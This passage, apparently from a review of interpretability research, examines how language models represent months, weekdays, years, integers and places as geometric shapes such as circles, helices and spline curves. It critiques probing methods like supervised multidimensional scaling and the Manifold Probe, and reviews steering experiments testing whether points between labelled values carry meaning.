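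Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the test on 17 million words of Wikipedia, taking the strength of each circle from the word counts instead of assuming an exponential. The average association at each gap explained 87% of the variation between individual pairs of months, so the assumed symmetry is close but not exact. After they rotated each predicted circle to line up with the measured one, the average cosine similarity between the predicted and measured month vectors was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. With shuffled month labels the average was 0.35, which shows how much the rotation, a small amount of fitting, contributes to the score.

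The circle doesn't depend on months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues deleted all associations between pairs of months from their Wikipedia table, and the embeddings still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that follow the seasons, such as "ski", which occurs more often with December than with August. Adding a few strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the order, but adding the words "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

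So far the theory explains months better than it explains the peaks for integers. If association declines exponentially with the gap between numbers, power falls steadily from slow waves to fast ones, without peaks at periods 10, 5 and 2. Those peaks would require numbers to become more strongly associated again at gaps of ten, or a separate cause, such as the uneven frequencies that were enough to produce peaks in the experiments of Fu and colleagues.

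The proofs cover word embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector. Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes inside large language models, but those models also adjust their vectors to the context. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the arrangement of the month vectors became more circular from layer to layer, which the theory doesn't yet explain.

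## Can the data choose the shape?

In the fits described so far, a researcher picked the shape beforehand and the regression measured how well it matched. Two recent methods use the activations to help choose the shape. Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling (SMDS) fits several candidate shapes to the same activations and ranks them. The Manifold Probe needs no list of candidates. It finds the functions of the label that a linear probe can predict best and builds a curve from them. Both have been tested mostly on dates, years and places, where the usual starting point is a straight line or a flat map.

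### A line that could be a semicircle

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places and of dated works, such as songs and films, through Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They kept the activation at the last token of each name and fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights:

minimise ‖Y − A·W‖² + λ‖W‖²

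"Language Models Represent Space and Time" fits probes that predict the label itself, Y, from the activations, A. A has one row per name, and Y holds the year, or the latitude and longitude. The paper takes the success of these probes as evidence that language models represent space and time linearly.

A linear probe for the year can score well even when the activations don't lie on a line. Suppose the activations for 1900 to 2000 lay on a semicircle, at the points (cos πy, sin πy), with y rising from 0 to 1 over the century. The first coordinate, cos πy, is nearly linear in y, so a linear probe would reach an R-squared of 0.986. On a full circle, the best possible R-squared is 0.61. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence against a closed loop than against a bend.

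A linear probe can read only the year from a straight line, but from a semicircle it can also read sin πy, which is high in the middle of the century and low at both ends. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2025) proves in general that the geometry of a representation fully determines which functions of the quantity are linearly readable. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) uses this link to explain why ordinary linear probes work. They succeed when the value itself is one of the readable functions and the rest of the activation interferes only a little.

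### Fitting a menu of shapes

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) chooses a shape by comparing how well several candidates fit. Its prompts describe three people, with sentences like "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", and end with a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". The label is the correct person's date, rescaled so that 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1.

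Each candidate shape is a rule for how far apart two labels should be. With δ as the difference between two labels, some of the rules give these distances:

| Shape | Ideal distance | 1 January to 1 July (δ = 0.497) | 1 January to 1 December (δ = 0.918) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Semicircle | 2·sin(πδ/2) | 1.41 | 1.98 |
| Circle | 2·sin(π·min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 2.00 | 0.51 |
| Clusters | 0 if the labels are equal, otherwise 1 | 1 | 1 |

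For the circle, distance is the length of the chord, the straight line between two points on a circle of radius 1. For 1 January and 1 December, 1 − δ is 0.082, so the chord length is 2·sin(0.082π) = 0.51. The two dates are close on the circle but nearly at opposite ends of the line. The full list has seven entries. The other three are a line and a semicircle in the logarithm of the label, and a "discrete circle", where distance is the number of steps around a ring.

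The aim is to find a linear projection W, from the activation space down to three dimensions, under which the distances between activations match the ideal ones:

L = Σ_(i<j) (‖W(x_i − x_j)‖² − d(y_i, y_j)²)²

Minimising this directly is slow, so Tiblias and colleagues solve an easier problem in two steps. They first use classical multidimensional scaling to convert the ideal distances into coordinates for each label. This method squares the distances, subtracts the row and column means, and keeps the leading eigenvectors. They then use ridge regression to predict those coordinates from the activations.

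For the circle, the squared chord length is 2 − 2·cos(difference in angle). If the dates are evenly spread, the first step of SMDS returns the cosine and sine of each date's angle, up to a rotation, so SMDS with a circle is the circular probe with a small ridge penalty. The same method also gives a probe for any other shape that can be written as a table of distances.

The projection has thousands of adjustable weights and at most 500 activations to fit, so the score is the stress on held-out activations:

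S = Σ_(i<j) (‖Wx_i − Wx_j‖ − d_ij)² / Σ_(i<j) d_ij²

The paper reports −log S, so higher is better.

### Which shapes won

Tiblias and colleagues ran the comparison on five instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Llama, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, and one small model each from the Qwen and Gemma families. The scores below come from the last token of the prompt.

| Question | Label | Best shape | −log S across the five models |
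|---|---|---|---|
| Who did it first? | Date | Circle | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| Who did it in spring? | Season | Clusters | 6.0 to 8.5 |
| Whose workshop ends first? | Duration, 1 day to 4 years | Log line | 2.8 to 3.4 |
| Who does it more often? | Frequency, daily to every 6 years | Log line | 3.7 to 3.9 |
| Who is oldest, given events on their birthdays? | Date of the event, 1900 to 2000 | Semicircle | 2.0 to 2.6 |
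| Who napped last? | Time of day | Circle in four models, semicircle in one | 1.1 to 1.5 |

The winning shapes are mostly the ones we would expect, and they agree across model families. A shape can win even when the model does the task poorly. The 8-billion-parameter Llama answered only 39% of the date questions correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three names, and the circle still won.

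A linear probe would predict the year of twentieth-century events well but miss the semicircle they form. The other results need more careful interpretation.

Many of the comparisons were close. On dates, in the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the circle scored 2.27, the discrete circle 2.21 and the semicircle 2.15. Ten-fold cross-validation repeated five times couldn't separate the top few shapes on most tasks, so Tiblias and colleagues refitted everything on 500 bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the same activations. After that, the best shape was significantly ahead on every task but one. But redrawing the same activations only makes the average score more precise. It doesn't make a gap of 0.06 any larger, and other prompts might reverse it. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that there may be no single best shape and that models may keep several geometries at once.

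The exception was a question about warm and cold months, which has only two labels, and almost any shape fits two points. The season question has a milder form of this problem. A linear projection can send its four averages to any four points, whether in a row, in a square or at the corners of a tetrahedron, unless the averages happen to fall in one plane. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the line scored 6.31, the circle 6.52, the semicircle 6.55 and the clusters 6.85. These are all excellent fits, but they show only that the model separates the four seasons cleanly.

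Only the discrete circle did badly on seasons, scoring about 2.8 to 3.0, and geometry alone explains why. Its rule puts neighbouring seasons 1 apart and opposite seasons 2 apart, but no square has sides of 1 and diagonals of 2. The closest fit from multidimensional scaling has sides of 1.41 and diagonals of 2, which gives a stress of 0.057 and a score of 2.86 even with perfect activations.

The cluster shape has a similar limit on dates. In three dimensions, at most four points can all be the same distance from each other, so 365 unrelated dates can't fit, and the cluster shape scores about 0.5. It would score badly even if the model stored the dates as unrelated vectors.

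Tiblias and colleagues also conclude that models reshape a representation to suit the question, because the same sentences about dates give a circle when the question asks who was first and clusters when it asks about seasons. But the comparison changes the labels as well as the question, and a fit to four season labels couldn't have produced a ring of 365 dates. A cleaner test would fit the date labels under both questions.

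### How high a score can go on nothing

The paper's check against overfitting is a shuffled-label control. In one version, the label combined an event's duration and starting day, and the shape was linear. The real labels scored 2.2 to 2.6 and the shuffled ones about 0.5. This suggests that the method doesn't force structure onto activations that have none.

The shuffled scores differ a lot between shapes, though, and the reason affects the whole ranking. If the projected points carry no information about the labels, the distance r between two of them is unrelated to the ideal distance d. The lowest stress that rescaling the projection can then reach is

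S = 1 − [(mean r)² / mean of r²] · [(mean d)² / mean of d²]

For labels spread evenly round a circle of radius 1, the mean chord is 4/π and the mean squared chord is 2, so the second bracket is 0.81. For a round two-dimensional Gaussian cloud the first bracket is π/4. The product is 2/π, which gives S = 0.36 and a score of 1.01. The same calculation for other shapes agrees well with the controls that Tiblias and colleagues ran:

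| Shape | Best score without information | Scores with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | 0.38 | 0.21 to 0.38 |
| Line, with evenly spread labels | 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.52 (log line) |
| Four clusters | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Circle | 1.01 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

Even before any activations are considered, stress therefore favours shapes whose ideal distances vary little from pair to pair, which gives a circle an advantage of 0.46 over a line.

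This largely explains why the circle scored higher than the line on the time of day. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the circle scored 1.21 and the line 0.72. In Qwen, the real labels scored only 0.07 higher than the shuffled ones. Tiblias and colleagues report that their method found no well-organised shape at the last token for this question. They found a clear circle at the token where the time appears, and they suspect that the two times in each prompt interfere.

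On dates, the real score is far above the control, by 0.9 to 2.1, so the activations do carry the date. But the circle's lead over the line was only 0.41 to 0.60 in the four models with bootstrap scores, not much more than its head start. The head start for dates is approximate, because the right answer to "who was first" tends to fall early in the year. The published controls cover only the winning shape for each task. Running controls for all seven shapes, and comparing each shape with its own control, would give a fairer ranking.

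The same caution applies to the paper's experiment with cities. Prompts named three people's home cities and asked who lived closest to one of them. Tiblias and colleagues compared four shapes for the label, which was now latitude and longitude:

| Shape | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat map | 1.93 | 1.77 | 1.95 |
| Cylinder | 2.07 | 1.91 | 2.07 |
| Great-circle distance | 2.12 | 1.98 | 2.07 |
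| Sphere | 2.29 | 2.14 | 2.25 |

The sphere scored highest in all three models, beating the flat map by 0.30 to 0.37, and the paper presents this as an improvement on Gurnee and Tegmark's flat projection. But for cities spread evenly over a globe, an uninformative three-dimensional cloud could score 1.40 on the sphere, against about 0.75 on a flat map three times as wide as it is high. Real cities are not spread evenly, so these figures are rough, but the sphere's built-in advantage may well be larger than the margin by which it beat the flat map. The great-circle rule has a built-in disadvantage, because it measures distances along the surface of the globe, which no arrangement of points in ordinary space can reproduce exactly.

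### Where the labels sit

Tiblias and colleagues raise a separate worry about the log line for durations, which is that their labels were themselves spaced logarithmically. The labels run through days, weeks, months and years up to four years, so there are many short durations and few long ones.

On a linear scale from 0 to 1, a day sits at 0.0007, a week at 0.005, a month at 0.02 and a year at 0.25. Most of the durations in the list fall in the first fiftieth of the range, so the fit depends mainly on a few long ones. On a log scale, the week moves to 0.27, the month to 0.47 and the year to 0.81. If a model only kept these durations distinct and in order, at roughly equal steps, the log scale would fit better than the linear one. The paper leaves open whether the compression comes from the model or the dataset. Testing durations at equal intervals, such as every ten days up to four years,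 would help to separate the two explanations.

SMDS can also find a subspace to intervene on. In the smaller Llama, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the first layer's activation at the date's last token, only within the subspace SMDS had found. Accuracy fell as the noise grew, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model evidently relies on the directions SMDS found for the date. But the noise scrambles positions in every direction of the subspace, so the result would look the same whether the activations formed a circle, a semicircle or a set of clusters.

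The paper acknowledges the method's main limit, which is that it tests only the shapes a researcher supplies, so the best of them can still describe the data poorly. None of the paper's candidate shapes combines a line with circles, as the generalized helix does.

### Learning the functions

The Manifold Probe removes the menu. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, starts from the assumption that an activation is a sum of two parts:

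x = φ(z) + η

Here z is the label, such as a release date of 1975.8, φ(z) is the point for that label on an unknown curve, and η is everything else the activation represents. Adding separate contents together in the same space is called superposition. The aim is to recover φ.

Any such curve can be written as a few functions of the label, each multiplied by its own direction:

φ(z) = u₁·f₁(z) + u₂·f₂(z) + … + u_d·f_d(z)

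The encoding fits for weekdays and integers had this form, with cosines and sines in the place of f₁ and f₂. Here the functions are unknown too. The probe finds each of them, along with the weights w and constant b that predict it from the activation, by minimising

Σ_i (f(z_i) − w·x_i − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f·J(f)

The first term is the ordinary error of a decoding fit, except that the target f can now change as well as the weights. Fixing f as the year gives the ridge regression of Gurnee and Tegmark, and fixing it as a cosine gives half of a circular probe.

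If f and w are both free, setting them to zero gives zero error. Modell therefore requires f to have mean 0 and mean square 1 over the training examples. Each later function must also be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, so the probe returns functions in order from most to least readable.

The function f needs some flexible form. Modell uses cubic B-splines, which are smooth bumps made of short cubic pieces, and writes f as a weighted sum of them:

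f(z) = β₁·h₁(z) + … + β_m·h_m(z)

For release dates between 1950 and 2020 there are 280 knots, the points where the pieces join, or about four for each year. A function this flexible could chase noise, so the last term of the objective penalises bending:

J(f) = ∫ f″(z)² dz

The penalty is zero for a straight line, whose second derivative is zero. For a wave of fixed height, it grows with the fourth power of the frequency. Over these 70 years, the penalty on a wave that repeats every decade is 7⁴ = 2,401 times the penalty on one that repeats every 70 years. For integers, the penalty on a wave of period 2 would be over six million times that on a wave of period 100. The weight λ_f is fitted to the data separately for each function, so the fit could still recover a strong short-period wave but might miss a weak one. The default penalty therefore suits years better than last digits.

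### One eigenvalue problem

For fixed penalties, the search has an exact solution. Suppose that f is known. The best w is then the ridge regression solution, and the error that remains depends only on β. It equals βᵀMβ, with

M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ_f·S

H has one row for each training example and one column for each spline function, with the column means subtracted. The matrix A = X(XᵀX + λ_w·I)⁻¹Xᵀ maps any target to its ridge prediction from the activations X, so I − A gives the part of the target that this prediction misses. S expresses the bending penalty in terms of β.

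The condition that f has a mean square of 1 becomes βᵀΣβ = 1, with Σ = HᵀH/n for n examples. Minimising one such expression while holding another fixed is a standard problem in linear algebra, and its solutions satisfy

Mβ = νΣβ

The solution with the smallest ν gives the most readable function, the next smallest gives the second most readable, and so on. Without the penalties, ν/n would equal 1 − R² on the training data, so the eigenvalues rank the functions by how well a linear probe predicts them. The unpenalised version is canonical correlation analysis. Modell reaches the same solution by alternating two ridge regressions, one for w with f fixed and one for f with w fixed, because this makes it easy to choose the penalties along the way.

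A second stage finds the direction for each function:

u_k = (1/n)·Σ_i f_k(z_i)·(x_i − x̄)

This is an encoding fit of the activations on f_k, and it gives the geometry more directly than the probe's weights w.

If the seven days of the week are equidistant in activation space, a circular probe with enough inputs still finds a perfect circle. The Manifold Probe, with a function space that allows any pattern over the seven days and no smoothness penalty, would find six functions. If the noise is the same in every direction, all six would be equally readable, and the calendar circle would not stand out from any other pattern. If instead two functions were much more readable than the rest and looked like a cosine and a sine, that would be evidence for a circle that the researcher hadn't imposed.

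A function can be read from the activation with an R-squared near 1 even if it moves the activation very little, provided that nothing else there interferes with it. The lengths of the directions u_k show how much each function contributes to the curve.

### Release dates and American places

Modell applied the probe to Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, using the residual stream of Llama 2 7B. Filtering left 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Each activation came from the last token of a string such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" or "Lake of the Ozarks". Each dataset was split evenly between training and testing. For places, the label has two coordinates, so the functions are smooth surfaces over a map, built from 40 by 80 knots.

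For release dates, the most readable function was very close to the year itself at every layer, and its test R-squared stayed close to that of a plain ridge regression on the year. This supports the simple probe. The search could return a straight line, so its top function should do at least as well as the year, and it could have done much better. But the method penalises bending, so it favours a straight line when the scores are close.

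The gain came from the functions after the first, which a regression on the year leaves out. Modell took the top five functions at layer 16 and applied a varimax rotation, which mixes them so that each is close to zero over most of its range. The rotated functions roughly correspond to decades, from the 1950s to the 2010s. Their test R-squared values were 0.44, 0.42, 0.39, 0.37 and 0.34, so a linear probe can tell the decades apart only loosely. Rotation leaves the average R-squared roughly unchanged, so the five original functions also averaged about 0.39.

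For places, the most readable function had a higher test R-squared than either latitude or longitude. This is not very surprising, because the search includes latitude, longitude and every mixture of them, as well as curved functions. At every layer, three functions were considerably more readable than all the others, which is more informative because a flat map has only two coordinates. The representation of the country therefore bends into at least one more dimension. After rotation, many of the top 32 functions were each concentrated on a single state. In both datasets, readability rose through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off.

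### Steering release dates

Gurnee and Tegmark argued that their probes revealed literal world models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, had little doubt about the results but rejected the argument, arguing that a correlation with space or time is not a causal model of either. An experiment can at least test whether the years on the curve affect what the model writes.

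Modell fitted a three-dimensional curve at each of the 32 layers and chose 1,400 works from the test set, 200 from each decade. Each prompt led the model to complete a work's release year. At the last token of the title, at one layer at a time, the experiment added a multiple of the curve's point for some target year:

x ← x + α·φ(z), with α = 100

Success was measured by the probability that the model would complete the prompt with a year within two years of the target. This probability peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work. It fell sharply after layer 15, much as the effect of the weekday circle did in Mistral, and returned to its unsteered level by about layer 20. The best layer also depended heavily on the target year. Except with targets in the 1950s, steering hardly changed the probability that the model answered with any year, so the intervention didn't simply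 break the model.

By the formula for u_k, φ(z) is already on the scale of the activations and estimates how far a work from year z typically lies from the average. Setting α to 100 therefore adds a hundred typical displacements, which puts the steered activation far outside the curve that the probe found. The original year is still present, but the addition is much larger. The experiment shows that the direction from the centre to a point on the curve carries a year that the later layers can use, but it is much weaker evidence about the curve's exact form. The experiment also did not include a comparison with steering along the plain year direction, so it remains unclear how much the bends contributed.

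### Assumptions that remain

The Manifold Probe still requires labels, and a researcher must specify the kind of space they lie in. This was an interval from 1950 to 2020 for release dates and a rectangle for places. The choice is harmless for years but matters for months. If months were placed on an interval from January to December, the splines would not force the ends of the curve to meet, so a closed loop would be a finding from the data. Periodic splines would make the loop an assumption. Researchers could easily check this by fitting both versions and comparing them on held-out data.

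The smoothness penalty also discourages sudden jumps, so a spline fitted to GPT-J's activations for the integers would smooth the jump at 100 into a steep slope.

The assumption that the label is independent of everything else the activation represents is harder to satisfy. The proof that the method recovers φ depends on it. When Modell computes the direction u for a function f, the average of f·η has to be zero, which happens only if the rest of the content doesn't vary with the label. Release dates can easily violate this assumption. Hip-hop recordings all come from the later part of the period, so if activations for hip-hop songs share a direction, that direction will correlate with the year and enter the estimated curve. American places have the same problem, because Spanish names are more common in the Southwest. In such cases the method recovers the curve of label averages, which mixes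 time with genre, or location with language.

This would also affect the steering experiment, because adding the point for 1995 may add some of the typical content of works from 1995 along with the date. A dataset balanced by genre within each decade would reduce the problem, but real songs and films can't be fully balanced. Full balance is possible with prompts that put invented dates into fixed sentences, like the weekday templates.

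Sample size is again a concern with templates, because the theory behind the Manifold Probe assumes many more examples than dimensions. The release-date dataset has nearly 15,000 training examples, and Llama 2 7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions. Modell estimates that the probe might need tens of thousands of examples for the largest current models. The suggested remedy for smaller datasets is to reduce the activations with PCA first, as Engels and colleagues did for weekdays, but this can discard parts of the curve that vary little.

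## Do the points between the labelled values mean anything?

A circle, a helix or a spline has a point for every value of the label, including values that no prompt contained. For weekdays, the seven averages fix seven places on the curve, and the fitted formula supplies the rest. People who steer along the curve usually assume that an activation halfway between Monday and Tuesday represents something between the two days. Gupta and colleagues call this the continuous manifold assumption.

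### What the averages leave open

Labelled activations can't test the assumption by themselves. Compare the ordinary weekday circle with a curve that goes round eight times in a week:

(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)) and (cos(16πa/7), sin(16πa/7))

At every whole number a, the two angles differ by a whole number of turns, so both curves pass through the same seven points in the same order. Halfway from Monday to Tuesday, at a = 0.5, the first curve is at 26° and the second is at 206°, on the opposite side of the circle. A regression on the seven days would give both curves the same R-squared, so the slower curve is simpler but no better supported by the data.

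The integer helix has the same problem. Its sine of period 2 is zero at every integer and 1 at 46.5. Activations for integers can't determine that sine's weight, so the helix's position for 46.5 depends on the regression software's default weight, usually zero.

Gupta and colleagues consider a point between labelled values meaningful only if ordinary inputs produce activations there and those activations affect the output as an intermediate value would.

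### Early signs of continuity

In Engels and colleagues' main plots, the days clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring corners. They then recorded Mistral 7B's layer 30 activations on phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for all seven days. They projected these onto the first two principal components of the activations for the plain day names. The early version of each day lay towards the previous day and the late version towards the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results. They concluded that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time.

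The evidence for this is a pair of plots. Engels and colleagues did not compare the shifts with the shifts caused by words unrelated to time, or test whether the shifts affect the model's output.

They also found words that fall between the labelled points. In Mistral's layer 8, "weekend" sits between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" sits between December and January. Ordinary text can therefore put activations in at least some of the gaps. But a weekend includes both Saturday and Sunday, so "weekend" may sit between them because it is equally associated with both days, not because it represents a moment between them.

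To test continuity, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with a single period of 100 to GPT-J's activations for the integers from 0 to 99, leaving out the ten that end in 3. They projected the activations for the missing numbers into the fitted space, and each landed roughly where they expected. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95. They took this as evidence that numbers lie on a real curve.

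The test supports the slow part of the helix, which consists of the line and the period-100 circle. It doesn't involve the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, and a number could be a step or two out of place and still look roughly right. It also covers only whole numbers, so correctly predicting where 93 lies is useful evidence for the curve, but not evidence that its point at 92.5 means anything.

### Steering along a closed curve

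Wurgaft and colleagues provided the best evidence for continuity in a language model. They asked Llama-3.1-8B 49 questions of the form "What day is two days after Monday?" and built a closed curve from its activations at layer 28:

1. They recorded the activation at the last token of each question and reduced it to at most 64 principal components.
2. They averaged the activations that share a correct answer, which gave seven averages of seven activations each.
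3. They gave each average a position on a loop, using its angle in the plane of the first two principal components. The order of the days therefore came from the activations and not from the calendar.
4. They joined neighbouring averages with cubic curves, choosing them so that the slope and the second derivative match wherever two pieces meet.

In each component, the curve's seven cubic pieces have 28 coefficients. Requiring the curve to pass through the averages gives 14 conditions, and requiring the pieces to join smoothly gives the other 14. The averages and the smoothness requirement therefore determine every point between the averages.

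To steer from one day to another, they placed 50 points along the curve. At each point, they overwrote the principal components of the last token's activation, ran the remaining layers and recorded the next-token probabilities, averaged over 16 questions. The probability passes through the days in order, as shown in the earlier comparison with straight-line steering.

They also measured how natural the outputs were. For this they fitted a second curve, through the seven average outputs that the model gives without any intervention. The distance from a steered output p to a point q on this curve is

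−log Σ √(p_i·q_i)

where i runs over the seven days and a class for all other words. Added up along the path, the distance to the nearest point on the curve was 0.34 for steering along the fitted curve and 0.93 for steering in a straight line. For months the figures were 0.36 and 1.09. Working in the opposite direction, they chose outputs along the second curve and searched for activations that would produce them. The activations they found lay closer to the fitted activation curve than a straight line did, with an R-squared of 0.77 against 0.42.

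These results show that the curve is a better route than the straight line. They are weaker evidence that the model uses the points between the labelled values, because the second curve is also an interpolation. In its own account of the work, the interpretability company Goodfire describes the model's ordinary weekday outputs as seven clusters in a rough circle. A steered output that matches the curve between two clusters looks like a blend of two typical answers, and the model might not give that output to any real question.

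### Seven plateaus

Gupta and colleagues built their weekday ring in nearly the same way but steered much earlier in the network. They changed the activation at the weekday's own token at layer 2, when almost all of the processing was still to come. For a sentence that names day s, the new activation is

x = a + σ(u) − c_s

Here a is the recorded activation, c_s is the average for day s, and σ(u) is the point at position u on the ring. For a Monday sentence, the formula subtracts the Monday average, adds a point from the ring and keeps whatever is specific to the sentence.

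The sentences were 140 plain statements that mention a weekday. A question about weekdays prompts the model to name a day, which could by itself force the output into seven categories. The seven day names received 74% of the next-token probability after the questions but only 2% after the statements.

When Gupta and colleagues moved around the ring in equal steps, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, so a plot of the total change against distance round the ring looks like a staircase. The activation at layer 28 changed in the same way. The contrast between days and gaps grew from layer 3 to layer 31, so it develops inside the network, not only when the model turns its final activation into words.

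Gupta and colleagues found the seven spokes of low sensitivity, where small changes at layer 2 alter layer 28 least, by computing the Jacobian

J = ∂h₂₈/∂x

Here h₂₈ is the activation at layer 28. Earlier studies found that ordinary activations tend to sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect downstream. Low sensitivity at a point therefore suggests that the model treats it as a normal activation. For points on the ring, the table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means the two are equal.

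| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, perpendicular to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral, a step along the ring has several times more effect between days than at a day. If the models represented the week continuously, the two effects would be about equal, because Monday evening would be as ordinary a value as Monday noon. The overall norm, which Gupta and colleagues used for their map of seven spokes, differs by only 12% in Llama. In GPT-2 XL, the difference is modest along the ring and almost absent in other directions. The evidence for discrete days is therefore strong for movement around the ring in Llama and Mistral, and much weaker elsewhere.

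The pattern could also be a side effect of the model having seven separate words for the days. To check, Gupta and colleagues removed the scores of the weekday tokens before computing the output probabilities. The pattern became considerably smaller but kept its seven peaks. They also saw it in random sets of other tokens, and the tokens that followed it most closely were not weekday names.

### Why steering near the output looks smooth

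Steering at layer 28 leaves only a few layers before the output. The last step of the model turns an activation into scores almost linearly, so moving steadily from Monday's average to Tuesday's moves the scores fairly steadily too. If Δ is Tuesday's score minus Monday's, Tuesday's share of the probability that goes to the two days is

1/(1 + e^(−Δ))

This is a smooth function, but how gradual it looks depends on the range of Δ. If Δ rises steadily from −5 to 5 along the path, Tuesday's share climbs from 10% to 90% over 44% of the distance. If intervening layers stretched the range to run from −25 to 25, the same climb would take only 9% of the distance and would look like a jump. Steering at an early layer leaves many later layers that can amplify some differences and suppress others. We would therefore expect smooth behaviour at layer 28 whether or not the model represents the week continuously.

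Gupta and colleagues confirmed the difference on the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 produced stepwise changes, and steering the answer position at layer 28 produced a smooth change. The comparison changes both the token and the layer. This is hard to avoid, because steering the weekday token succeeds about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and stops working by layer 22, while steering the answer position has no success before layer 18. The early ring also represents the day in the question, and the late ring represents the day in the answer. The model could treat the day in the question as one of seven states and still spread its probability gradually over the possible answers.

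### What might fill the gaps

Time of day is the obvious candidate for what the points between two days represent. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." using 22 clock hours and all seven days. In Llama's activations, the first principal component followed the hour, while the second and third contained the weekday ring. The hour direction was almost perpendicular to the weekday plane, and 99.8% of the variation among the averages for different hours lay outside that plane.

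A small part of the variation fell in the plane, in the direction Engels and colleagues had reported. Early hours moved a day towards the previous one, and late hours towards the next. But the largest shift was 6.3°, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, so if the angle represented time continuously, with each day's average at noon, midnight should lie about 26° from that average.

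They then tested whether the model uses the angle to tell the time. They ended prompts just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and calculated the average hour the model predicted. Moving the activation at "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A random change of the same size had a similarly small effect. A change of the same size along the difference between activations for late and early phrases, with the part along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model represents the time of day at the weekday token, but in a different direction from the ring.

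The gaps might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves.", with five levels of preference between the two days. They recorded the layer 28 activation at the final full stop. If uncertainty moved the activation around the ring, an even split between Monday and Wednesday would put it near Tuesday. Averaging the Monday and Wednesday activations would also give Tuesday's angle, but at a point closer to the centre.

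The activations stayed close to the spoke of one of the two named days and moved inwards as the preference for that day weakened. At an even split, they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the prompt expressed certainty. When the prompt favoured the other day, 76% to 95% of them lay along that day's spoke. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. For neighbouring days, however, the two spokes are too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly.

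Distance from the centre appears to follow the model's confidence, which gives a meaning to some unlabelled points. Gupta and colleagues measured this relationship but didn't intervene on the radius, so it isn't yet clear that later layers use it. Wurgaft and colleagues saw something similar in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. When they asked for days up to 20 days ahead, the model became less certain as the number grew, and the averages formed separate rings, one for each range of numbers. Steering around a ring still took the answer through the days in order, and the probabilities were more spread out on the rings for larger numbers.

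Finally, Gupta and colleagues looked for anything else in ordinary writing that might produce activations between the days. They collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the weekday plane and the other 32,799 for the analysis. The activations for one day were spread over a typical distance of 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart, so the excerpts at first seemed to fill the gaps.

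Most of this spread came from the preceding text, which moved all seven days together. To show this, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven resulting activations. The spread fell to 0.23, and seven separate clusters appeared. The subtraction wouldn't have hidden a real movement around the ring, because rotating all seven days about the centre doesn't change their average.

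But the later layers receive the activation without this subtraction, so some real activations for Monday must lie in the gap towards Tuesday, at least in the plane's two dimensions, and still represent Monday. The day an activation represents depends on the context as well as on its position in the plane.

### Integers, years and colour

Gupta and colleagues caution that they studied only weekdays, which take seven separate values and so are especially likely to form a ring that looks discrete. They also note that researchers don't fully understand what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies normal activations. The high sensitivity between days might partly reflect a spline that follows the wrong path there, although anyone who steers along the same spline would have the same problem.

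Each integer, like each weekday, usually has its own word. Text does contain 46.5, but a model typically reads it as several tokens, and the activation at "46" can't depend on the ".5" that follows. Activations at whole-number tokens therefore give no evidence about half-integers. A researcher would have to take the activation at the last token of "46.5" and check whether it lies near the midpoint of 46 and 47. A sensitivity test like the weekday one would also show whether the ten digits on the period-10 circle sit on ten plateaus.

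A continuous curve is more natural for years, because the points between 1970 and 1980 are other years. Modell's decimal release dates left few long gaps between labelled values. The steering results suggest that intermediate points are meaningful on the scale of a few years, but they don't show that the model distinguishes the start of 1975 from the end.

The smooth shape of the year curve doesn't help us decide whether the points between labelled years mean anything, because the word-association theory of Karkada and colleagues, which also covers years, predicts only where the vectors for existing words should lie.

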